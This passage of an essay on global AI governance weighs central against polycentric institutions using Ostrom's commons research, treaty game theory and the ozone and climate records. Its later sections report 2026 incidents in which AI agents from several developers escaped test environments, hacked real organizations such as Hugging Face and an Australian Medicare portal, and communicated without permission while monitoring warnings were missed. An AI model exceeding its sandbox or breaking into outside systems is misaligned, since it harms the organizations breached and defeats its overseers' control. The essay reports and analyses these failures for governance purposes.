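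The WTO has since become a less encouraging example. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can now leave it unresolved by appealing to a court with no judges. Centralization gave the WTO its power, but one large member could still disable its appeals process, which is essential to settling disputes.

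Cihon and colleagues found that central bodies are also slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. If an AI treaty took 91 months, many generations of models would be released before it was ready. A central body must also choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept.

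With many bodies to choose from, countries and companies can look for the one that suits them. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping. Wealthy countries did this when they moved talks on intellectual property out of a UN trade body, where poorer countries had more influence, and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums and got a ban that the original talks had not produced.

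Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but warned that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They left the choice open and advised watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill the gaps between them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours many bodies more firmly, and recommends expanding the existing network rather than consolidating it.

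*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 article in *Global Public Policy and Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from Ostrom's work. It looks at why the United States, China and the EU fail to cooperate. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, the article recommends several governance mechanisms that interact but operate independently, along with monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways to resolve conflicts. It would also have international organizations supply trustworthy information.

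According to that summary, the article treats global AI governance itself as a common good. Any of the three powers can try to shape AI worldwide, but if one dominates, the others can't. This describes the rivalry well, but the shared good here is influence, and dividing it fairly among the three powers could still leave everyone exposed to a catastrophe.

The summary also links the recommendation to Ostrom's eighth principle, but the principle doesn't quite fit because mechanisms that operate independently are polycentric, not nested. The difference matters most for sanctions. A Valencian farmer who broke the rules had a court above him, but if China or the United States broke an AI agreement, the other powers would have to punish it themselves, at some cost to their own economies.

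The choice between one body and many should depend on what a second body does. Suppose two institutes test a model, each catches 80% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer needs approval from both, only 4% of the dangerous ones get through. If it can choose which institute to use, at least 20% get through, and more if it knows which one is easier to fool.

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed a day later. The United States, where Boeing is based and whose regulator had certified the model, grounded it on 13 March. A system that left the decision to the US regulator would have kept the aircraft flying longer.

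This favours having several independent bodies test models and raise alarms, as long as a developer can't pick the most lenient one. It also favours a single minimum standard for what no country may permit, because if there were two, a company could move to wherever the weaker one applied. An International AI Organization (IAIO) could maintain that standard while national institutes did the testing.

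Cihon and colleagues also raise the possibility that the main obstacle is geopolitics rather than how institutions are structured. The states with the strongest technology have tended to oppose limits on it, as they have with autonomous weapons, and a new organization can't change that by itself. Trump and Xi have agreed to warn each other when something goes wrong, but a minimum standard would require each to let someone else judge what his country's companies may build.

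## Whether agreements at lower levels add up to global control

The United States and China may take years to accept a common standard for AI, if they ever do. In the meantime, companies, states and groups of countries can each reduce the risk a little, and their efforts might add up. Elinor Ostrom made this argument about climate change after the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 failed to produce a binding treaty.

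### Ostrom's case for acting before a treaty

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, and everyone shares the benefit whether or not they helped. The usual theory of collective action therefore predicts that nobody will cut emissions until an outside authority forces them to. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) replied that this theory had already failed for small and medium-sized groups, many of which cooperate without being forced.

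She also disputed that the benefits are only global. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. These are co-benefits, gains people get for themselves from an action that also helps everyone else. In a companion article, *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions* (Ostrom, 2012), she called such overlapping effects "nested externalities" because one decision can affect a household, a city, a region and the planet at once.

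By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had already pledged to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels. Ten north-eastern states were auctioning emission permits to power stations, and the European Union ran a permit market for about 12,000 industrial plants.

Ostrom's argument assumes that cutting emissions has co-benefits, without which few people would act first, and that each small cut helps by itself. She thought each cut did help, because greenhouse gas emissions don't have to pass some threshold before they cause damage.

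Ostrom expected early action to make a treaty easier to reach and carry out, because people build trust more easily in small and medium-sized groups. Any treaty would also depend on the same cities, companies and agencies to make the cuts. But she did not think their efforts could replace a treaty. "Building a global regime is a necessity," she wrote in the companion article. Dorsch and Flachsland (2017), in *A Polycentric Approach to Global Climate Governance*, also read her as considering international policy necessary but not sufficient.

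Ostrom also described how separate efforts can fail. Under one carbon-credit scheme, refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much by destroying a waste gas, HFC-23, as by selling refrigerants. Some seem to have produced the gas mainly to collect the credits. A study of 93 projects under the same scheme found that most of the consultants hired to check them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Safety certificates for AI could attract similar gaming if they were worth money and hard to check.

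### Which safety work pays its developer

Ostrom's first premise holds for some AI safety work. The entries in this table are judgments, not measurements.

| Safety work | What the developer gains | Where the gain runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions reliably | Customers will pay for a model they can depend on | Rare failures that customers never see |
| Protecting model weights | Rivals can't copy an expensive product | Defences against a foreign intelligence service may cost more than the company would lose |
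| Keeping agents out of other people's systems | Fewer lawsuits and scandals | Break-ins that nobody traces to the developer |
| Refusing to help with biological weapons | A better reputation | Few customers will pay for it, and some researchers find refusals a nuisance |
| Delaying a risky release | Perhaps some trust from investors and governments | Customers move to a rival |

Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to make their models reliable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training made the model more helpful as well as less likely to make things up, so the company had a commercial reason to do it.

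This co-benefit can speed up the race that makes other safety work necessary, because a more obedient model is a better product and its revenue helps pay for the next, more capable one. Home insulation mostly lacks this drawback.

Delay is at the other end of the table, because a developer that waits while its rivals continue loses sales and perhaps its place at the frontier. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness, since it did little about harm to outsiders.

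Climate policy has the same limit. In a chapter of *Property in Land and Other Resources* (Cole and Ostrom 2012), Jouni Paavola cites an estimate that about a third of the emission cuts needed by 2030 would save money. He adds that voluntary schemes may do best at these cuts, or achieve only these, and that governments may have to bring about the rest. The hypothetical firm in the earlier example likewise took much less precaution than would have been best for the world.

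Governments get larger co-benefits than companies do. A country that makes developers test their models for hacking ability protects its own hospitals and banks and learns how to regulate. A large country also bears more of the harm from a catastrophe than a developer does. Ostrom's first premise is therefore more convincing for large countries than for developers, and these countries have a good reason to regulate AI without waiting for each other.

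### When each effort helps and when it doesn't

Ostrom's second premise holds for some AI dangers and fails for others. Suppose twelve companies emit equal amounts of carbon dioxide and eleven of them cut their emissions by half. The total falls by 46%. If the twelve companies each had a small and independent chance of losing control of a model, and eleven of them halved that chance, the total risk would also fall by about 46%.

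Misuse can work differently. If eleven companies refuse to release a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the twelfth publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the eleven refusals achieve very little.

Restraint can also shift activity elsewhere, even when no company moves to a country with looser rules. Ostrom pointed out that protecting one forest may raise the price of timber and encourage people to cut down another. Something similar happens when a careful developer withholds a model and its customers pay a careless rival instead. If that money financed the rival's next training run, the first company's caution could increase the total risk.

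### How many states would keep a treaty

Even if early action builds trust, states still need a reason to keep the treaty that follows. Because no authority can compel them, the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. The economist Scott Barrett has shown how hard this is to achieve when many countries are involved.

In a simple version of his problem, each state chooses whether to make an effort, such as limiting emissions. The effort lowers that state's payoff by 2.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state acting alone loses 1.5, so none will. States that sign a treaty do whatever is best for the members as a group. If *k* members make the effort, each of them gets *k* − 2.5, while each state outside the treaty gets *k*.

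| Members | Each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, because the effort isn't worthwhile and they don't make it | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two would stop |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 190 | 187.5 | 189 |

Only the treaty with three members is stable. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop making the effort, so the one that left loses its 0.5. A fourth member would gain by leaving, since the treaty would continue without it. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest number for which the effort is worthwhile.

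With three members out of 190 states, the treaty produces a total gain of 562.5 for the world, less than 2% of the 35,625 possible if every state made the effort. But if only three states could build frontier AI, all of them would be members, and the treaty would achieve everything that restraint could. This is one of the better reasons to think that AI could be easier to govern than the climate, but it depends on the small number of capable states rather than on layers of governance below them.

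The result also depends heavily on the numbers. If each state lost 3.5 through restraint instead of 2.5, a treaty would need at least four members, so three states couldn't sustain one. Even with a loss of 2.5, a treaty would fail if only two states could build frontier AI, because each would lose 2.5 to gain 2.

Other states might also learn to build frontier AI. A fourth state would do better by staying outside the treaty, getting 3 instead of 1.5. In Barrett's problem, the original three can tolerate a fourth staying out because each of them still gains 0.5. But they might not be able to tolerate a newcomer whose model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

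The simple version also assumes that everyone can see who is making the effort. Suppose one of the three states cheats in secret. It gets 2 from the others' efforts without making any itself if they don't notice, and nothing if they do, because the treaty collapses. It would get 0.5 by complying, so it will cheat unless the chance of being caught is at least 75%.

The required chance of detection rises toward 100% as the prize for winning the race grows. If secretly reaching the most powerful AI first were worth another 8, the chance of detection would have to be at least 95%. Governments don't yet have a reliable way to detect a hidden training run.

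### Should punishment be local or global?

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) provides more direct support for starting at lower levels. Its mathematical model has a population of 100, whose members meet in groups of four. Each member starts with some wealth and can contribute a tenth of it to prevent a disaster. If fewer than three of the four contribute, there is a probability *r*, the risk, that everyone in the group loses what they have left.

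Members can contribute, free-ride, or contribute and pay a tax to support an institution that fines free-riders. They tend to copy members who are doing better, and occasionally choose at random. A global institution can fine every free-rider once 25 of the 100 members pay the tax. A local institution can fine free-riders in its own group once one of the group's four members pays.

| Risk of disaster if a group fails | Groups that succeed with a global institution | Groups that succeed with local institutions |
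|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At low risk, support for the global institution doesn't last. When enough people support it, free-riding disappears and the institution seems unnecessary. Members who contribute but skip the tax then do slightly better than those who pay it, and others copy them. Once fewer than 25 supporters remain, the fines stop and free-riding returns. Local institutions lose supporters too, but not all at the same time, so some groups always have enough supporters.

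The gap in the first row is very large, but the model leaves out harm that spreads between groups, which makes global risk hard to govern. In the model, a group that fails loses only its own wealth. With AI, a failure in one place could harm everyone, so even a 97.6% success rate might not be enough. If 25 groups each had that chance of success and their outcomes were independent, all 25 would succeed only about 54% of the time.

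The model's local institutions also have no higher institution above them, so the model supports polycentric governance rather than nesting. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that small groups could later make agreements with one another, but they didn't model that step.

The local institutions benefit mostly from being small, since small groups find it easier to organize. The few states able to build frontier AI would also be a small group if they signed a treaty, even though they are on different continents. The result is therefore a better argument against requiring every country's consent before starting, and it gives no reason to oppose a treaty among those few states.

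When the risk is high, groups do well under either kind of institution, and most would do well without one. So convincing governments that the danger is serious may matter more than choosing the right arrangement of institutions.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Cooperation is also easier if everyone knows how much action is enough. Suppose a catastrophe is certain beyond a known limit, and staying below that limit is well worth the cost. Each country then knows that breaking an agreement to stay below the limit would bring the catastrophe on itself. According to Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, fear of the catastrophe in effect enforces such a treaty.

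*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains why a few large countries can help here. If China and the United States know that neither can prevent the catastrophe without the other, each has reason to act once it is confident that the other will. They then have a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a dilemma in which each always gains by cheating, especially if they can talk to and observe each other.

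*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment on what happens when nobody knows where the limit is. Students in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece and up to ten more at €1 apiece. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15 when the group fell short, so each player was better off buying a share as long as the others did too. Groups generally coordinated well in this version, and also when they knew the limit but were unsure how much they would lose.

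In another version, the limit could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each extra chip bought in that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the usual €0.05, but the chip cost €1. Although the group as a whole gained €2 from each chip, the buyer got back less than he or she paid, and cooperation collapsed.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain limit makes catastrophe "all but guaranteed" in these games, although people still cooperate more than they do with no limit.

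Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would survive uncertainty below a certain level and collapse above it, and their experiments strongly supported the prediction. With the prices above, that level is a range about 16 chips wide. Within a narrower range, each €1 chip reduces the buyer's own expected loss by at least €1.

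Nobody can place the limit for AI that precisely. Developers don't know which ability, or which size of training run, would make a catastrophe likely. METR couldn't be sure whether AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, even with the company's internal data.

The size of the loss matters as well as the uncertainty, so this may not be as bad a sign for an AI treaty as it seems. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, every chip would be worth its price even if the limit could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that believed AI could destroy its country would have a similarly strong reason to keep an agreement, even if it didn't know exactly where the danger began. Governments that doubt the danger, or expect it to fall mostly on others, are more like the students with €15 at stake.

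The players were also students, in groups of ten, with small sums at stake. Three governments could do better because they would have years to negotiate and could send inspectors, or they could do worse because they have more to gain from winning.

### Five large commons

Evidence from real institutions is harder to find. In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) compared five cases, each spanning 20 to 40 years, to see whether Ostrom's design principles apply on a large scale.

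| Case | Nesting | Did nesting seem to help? | Condition of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian forests | Little before 1998, more afterwards | Possibly, at first | Continued decline |
| Rhine River | Yes | Yes | Partial improvement |
| Great Barrier Reef | Minimal for its size | No clear effect | Partial improvement |
| Ozone layer | Yes | No clear effect | Partial improvement |
| Atlantic bluefin tuna | Yes | No clear effect | Continued decline |

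The paper is inconsistent about tuna. Its summary of the principles describes national rules nested within a treaty, but a later passage describes both the tuna and Indonesian cases as lacking nesting. Either way, nesting predicts success poorly in this small group. Clear boundaries and monitoring of the resource's condition were better predictors, since they helped explain the results in all five cases.

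The Rhine and tuna fishery treaties have similar layers but had different results. Eight countries and about 60 million people share the Rhine basin. By the 1990s, concentrations of several pollutants had fallen to half their 1960s levels. Upstream and downstream countries had agreed on how to share the costs, and large companies reported their discharges and faced penalties for polluting. No one monitored or penalized farmers, and their pollution remained a problem.

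The tuna treaty's members bargained over catch limits every year. Governments lobbied for their own fishing industries and often ignored or manipulated scientific advice. Fleischman and colleagues suggest that nations acting for their fleets may have contributed greatly to the failure. Governments that host profitable AI developers could easily do the same, and adding layers of governance beneath them wouldn't remove the temptation.

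None of the three international systems had effective penalties between countries, yet the Rhine and the ozone layer improved. Civil society groups put pressure on governments in both cases, and scientific agreement about the problem was especially important for ozone. AI treaties would probably have weak penalties too, so early work on shared measurements and public scrutiny could be valuable even without a court.

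Fleischman and colleagues chose the cases for their variety, the research already available, and the team's familiarity with them. They describe the results as a source of hypotheses, not a strong test.

Commons research has shown that people often cooperate without a central authority and that some very large resources recover under a treaty, but not that agreements at lower levels can control a global risk by themselves. The ozone layer was the only one of the five cases that concerned the whole planet, and countries negotiated a global treaty to protect it.

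### Why the ozone treaty worked

That treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is the best evidence that countries can manage a global danger without a world government. Every UN member has ratified it, and they have eliminated nearly all production of the main ozone-destroying gases. In 2022 its scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

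The history of the Montreal Protocol partly supports Ostrom. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and a few other countries took similar steps. These measures showed that industry could do without CFCs for some uses.

But the conditions were unusually good. Only a few companies made the gases, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, took part in the early negotiations. Chemists found substitutes, so DuPont could sell those instead. American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, mainly because a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer. Richer countries paid developing ones to switch, and the treaty restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out.

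Frontier AI also has few producers, but no safer substitute does the same job for the same customers. A developer that agreed not to train a more capable model would give up the product it hoped to sell.

Emissions of a banned gas are also easier to detect than a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. Researchers later traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, without needing China's permission to measure the atmosphere, and emissions then dropped again. A secret training run leaves no such trace that other countries can sample from their own territory.

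Paavola's chapter in Cole and Ostrom reports that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases also did more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first climate treaty with binding targets. Those gases trap heat too, and by one estimate phasing them out cut greenhouse emissions four times as much as Kyoto did. Ozone was easier to negotiate because fewer parties were involved and the cuts cost less.

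### What the climate record shows so far

The record on climate change since Ostrom wrote is mixed. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the expected warming was 3 to 3.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by about 2.8°C this century under current policies, and by 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. That is real progress, but even the lower estimate is above the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

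The pledges still fall well short of what is needed to limit warming to 2°C. Global emissions in 2035 would have to be about 35% lower than in 2019, but the pledges would reduce them by only about 15%. The 15% estimate included the United States' pledge, and the United States left the agreement in January 2026. Total emissions reached a new high in 2024.

Some of the progress came about as Ostrom hoped. Early buyers and national subsidies helped make solar panels and batteries cheap, so many countries now cut emissions to save money. But one of her best examples, the EU's permit market, also depended on compulsion. The EU can fine companies that emit more than their permits allow, and plants in the market emitted about half as much in 2024 as in 2005. This supports acting at the middle layers, below a global treaty, but not relying on voluntary pledges.

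Nobody can tell how much of the improvement the Paris Agreement caused, because no one can observe the same decade without it. Cheap technology might have lowered emissions anyway, or the agreement might have helped create the market for that technology.

AI safety could have a similar turning point if someone found a way to build powerful models that was both cheaper and safer. Even developers outside any treaty would then adopt it for their own benefit. Until then, Ostrom's argument gives states good reason to regulate and make smaller agreements. But climate policy has needed ten years to close only part of its gap, and several generations of frontier models can appear in two years.

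## Learning from failures that may not stay local

Slow treaties would matter less if countries and companies could learn quickly from each other's mistakes. Ostrom saw such learning as an advantage of many self-governing groups. The best rules for a complicated resource are hard to find, so its users have to learn by trial and error. Ostrom and colleagues argued that if many groups try different rules at the same time, any one group is as likely to go wrong as before, but a disaster across the whole region becomes much less likely.

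The grasslands of southern Siberia, Mongolia and northern China illustrate this. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group ownership and move their animals between seasonal pastures. Russia and China set up state collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided its pasture among households. About three-quarters of the pasture on the Russian side became degraded, compared with more than a third on the Chinese side and a tenth in Mongolia. Russia's mistakes didn't ruin Mongolia's pasture, and satellite images showed which country had done best.

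Replacing many systems with one can remove this protection. In Nepal, the government built the Chiregad irrigation system to replace five that farmers had run themselves. Its designers concentrated on the engineering and didn't study the farmers' rules. By 1999 the new system had never reliably supplied more than two of the villages the old systems had served. A mistake in one of the five old systems would probably have left the other four with water.

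Nesting adds a form of backup. Marshall quotes Ostrom's observation that people can turn to a larger system when a small one fails, and to smaller systems when a large one fails. He cautions that extra units and layers also have drawbacks, and that the added protection may not always outweigh them.

### Six failures or one

If six groups each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million. For six villages with separate pastures, the chance that all of them fail matters most, because any village that succeeds can help its neighbours and show them what it did differently.

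The chance that at least one group fails is far higher. All six succeed with probability 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, so the chance of at least one failure is 26.5%. This is the relevant risk if a single failure can harm everyone.

Adding more groups makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. With twelve groups that each have a 5% risk of failure, it is practically impossible for all of them to fail, but the chance of at least one failure rises to 46%. For six groups together to be as safe as a single group with a 5% risk, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.85%.

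Ostrom's argument therefore assumes that a failure stays where it happens. Some mistakes in AI governance do stay local. For example, a country that chooses a poor way to license auditors can learn from a neighbour that chose a better one, and most of the harm in the meantime may be modest. But a developer that tries an inadequate way to contain a very dangerous model could harm every country at once, including those that did everything right.

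### When failures share a cause

The figure of 1 in 64 million also assumes that the failures are unrelated. Suppose instead that all six groups depend on one supplier, and that there is a 2% chance of an error by the supplier that makes all of them fail. Each group still has a total risk of 5%, so its chance of failing through its own mistakes, *q*, has to satisfy

(1 − 0.02) × (1 − *q*) = 0.95

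This gives a *q* of about 3.1%. The table compares this case with fully independent failures and with failures that always happen together.

| Cause of failure | All six fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own mistakes | 1 in 64 million | 26.5% |
| A 2% risk from a shared supplier, plus own mistakes | 1 in 50 | 18.7% |
| The same mistake by all six | 1 in 20 | 5% |

The shared supplier makes it more than a million times as likely that all six groups fail. It also lowers the chance that at least one fails, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, variety has no value as a backup, and the safer course would be for everyone to use the best available method, provided somebody could identify it. Shared causes are most dangerous when the world could cope with one failure but not with several at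 once.

In 2026, several AI developers turned out to have such a supplier in Irregular, a security company that ran hacking tests for them in an environment that should have had no internet access but did. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organizations during these tests. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches were all part of the same issue. If four developers each had an independent 5% chance of making such an error, the chance of all four making it would be 1 in 160,000. If all four relied on one contractor with the same 5% chance of error, the chance of all four being affected would be 1 in 20.

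Copies of one model have even more in common. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. One experimental model was behind most of the activity, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the model's training had reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the breach. Agents with the same training are likely to share the same flawed behaviour, so they are poor checks on one another.

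### How fast a warning must travel

Learning from other people's mistakes also requires hearing about them in time. A herder may take years to ruin a pasture, which gives the neighbours years to notice, but AI agents can do a lot of damage in days.

Suppose one developer has an accident and five others have the same hidden weakness. Each of the five has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a similar accident until it hears about the first. The chance that at least one of them has an accident before the warning arrives is 3.4% if the warning takes a week and 34% if it takes 83 days. The daily risk is invented, but 83 days is how long Australia's government waited in 2026 to hear about a breach of its own systems.

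### The incidents of 2026

The table shows how long information took to reach people in five sets of cases. Dates for the Medicare portal are in Australian time.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI contacted it by 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
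| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | During the contractor's investigation | 18 September |
| One company (Meta) | By late July | Late July | During the contractor's investigation | August |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). People familiar with the investigation, quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said OpenAI didn't realize what its agents had done until well after the threat was under control and the FBI had heard about it. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI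 to investigate. It linked its agents to the attack the next day and disclosed this on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later.

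On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into a related problem. The investigation's leaders didn't understand the importance of what the other team had seen in May. They fixed the problem they knew about and let testing resume. The repairs were complete on 8 July, and agents got back onto the internet the same day.

A warning did not get from one team to another inside a single company. This is the lowest link in any nested system, and the people involved presumably wanted the same outcome. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

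Independent researchers couldn't fully examine that failure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, without anyone noticing at the time. It reached some non-public files, though both OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that it saw patients' records.

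Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

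Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It informed the national cybersecurity agency the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. But the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. He said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and that an investigation would also look at why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

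The breach happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it immediately, it would have had another reason to stop and check how well it was containing its agents. That would have given the company a better chance of preventing the second incident, though it might still have failed, given how it treated the warning of 27 June.

#### Anthropic, Google and Meta

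Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. That day it found signs that models might have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the two organizations it had reached hadn't detected anything.

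Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a case from January. The company had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the search overlooked a set of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Staff found the case in August while gathering records for METR. The prospect of an outside review therefore helped uncover a case that a quick internal review had missed.

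Irregular told the other developers about its problem in late July. Google's incidents had taken place in May, when Gemini got into three companies' systems. Google informed the companies and the federal authorities but did not disclose the incidents publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google argued the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognized its mistake.

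That position would be reasonable if the only purpose of disclosure were to compensate victims. But other developers could have learned from the case, including from the good news that the model stopped. Google also judged the seriousness of its own incident. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, pointed out that by then Google was one of the few leading developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse.

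Meta confirmed its incident in August, after the news site The Information reported it. Meta blamed an error by Irregular for giving the model internet access. It didn't name the company affected or explain what its model had changed in that company's systems.

### Which layer noticed

No regulator discovered any of these cases. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, OpenAI and Anthropic found other breaches by reviewing old records, and a contractor informed Google and Meta. Journalists then made the Google and Meta cases public. The EU's commissioner admitted in November that the Commission had also learned of some cases from the press.

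Developers learned quickly once the first case was public. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told its other clients. Within about two weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, four competing developers had learned that their models had entered other organizations' systems. This closely resembles the learning between neighbours that Ostrom described, and no government ordered it.

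Anthropic took about three months to discover its April incident, but only three days to notify the victims and three more to tell the public. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, observed that Anthropic found its breaches because it went looking, and that nobody knows how common autonomous hacking by AI is. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, also quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and action by regulators for such mistakes.

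There have probably been many more incidents than the cases above. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have affected them. On the same day Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial. Some of OpenAI's agents did little more than leave spam-like messages for one another on public websites.

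Developers were also the first to act, by halting their tests. Governments followed weeks or months later. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states told it to preserve documents. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and now plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### Laws that take years

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the act.

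METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. It found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would have doubled nine times while the EU was preparing to enforce its law, an increase of about 500-fold. Growth since 2024 has been faster. METR estimated a length of under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

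A model that can handle tasks 500 times as long isn't 500 times as dangerous. A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails at half of the tasks of that length, so nobody could leave it to do a day's work unsupervised. METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear right answers, unlike much of what people do at work. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

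The five-year figure also overstates the EU's delay. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version that covered them, so about three years is a fairer measure. Even over three years, the length of tasks would have grown about 40-fold at METR's slower rate.

Lower layers can move faster. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025 and the law was in force a year later, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A company can stop a test within hours. Having several layers is useful because the fast ones can deal with an emergency while the slow ones work on lasting rules. But companies, the fastest layer, also have the most to lose from stopping, and OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June to continue.

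### The case for learning from small failures

Supporters of learning by trial and error can point out that the world survived all these incidents and changed as a result. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and strengthened its monitoring. Developers have since paused other work and let in outside reviewers, and legislators have proposed new laws.

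A serious accident can also make governments act much faster than usual. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitoring stations picked up the radiation. By September countries had agreed on a treaty that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. If a frightening but limited AI accident had the same effect, governments could create an international duty in five months instead of many years.

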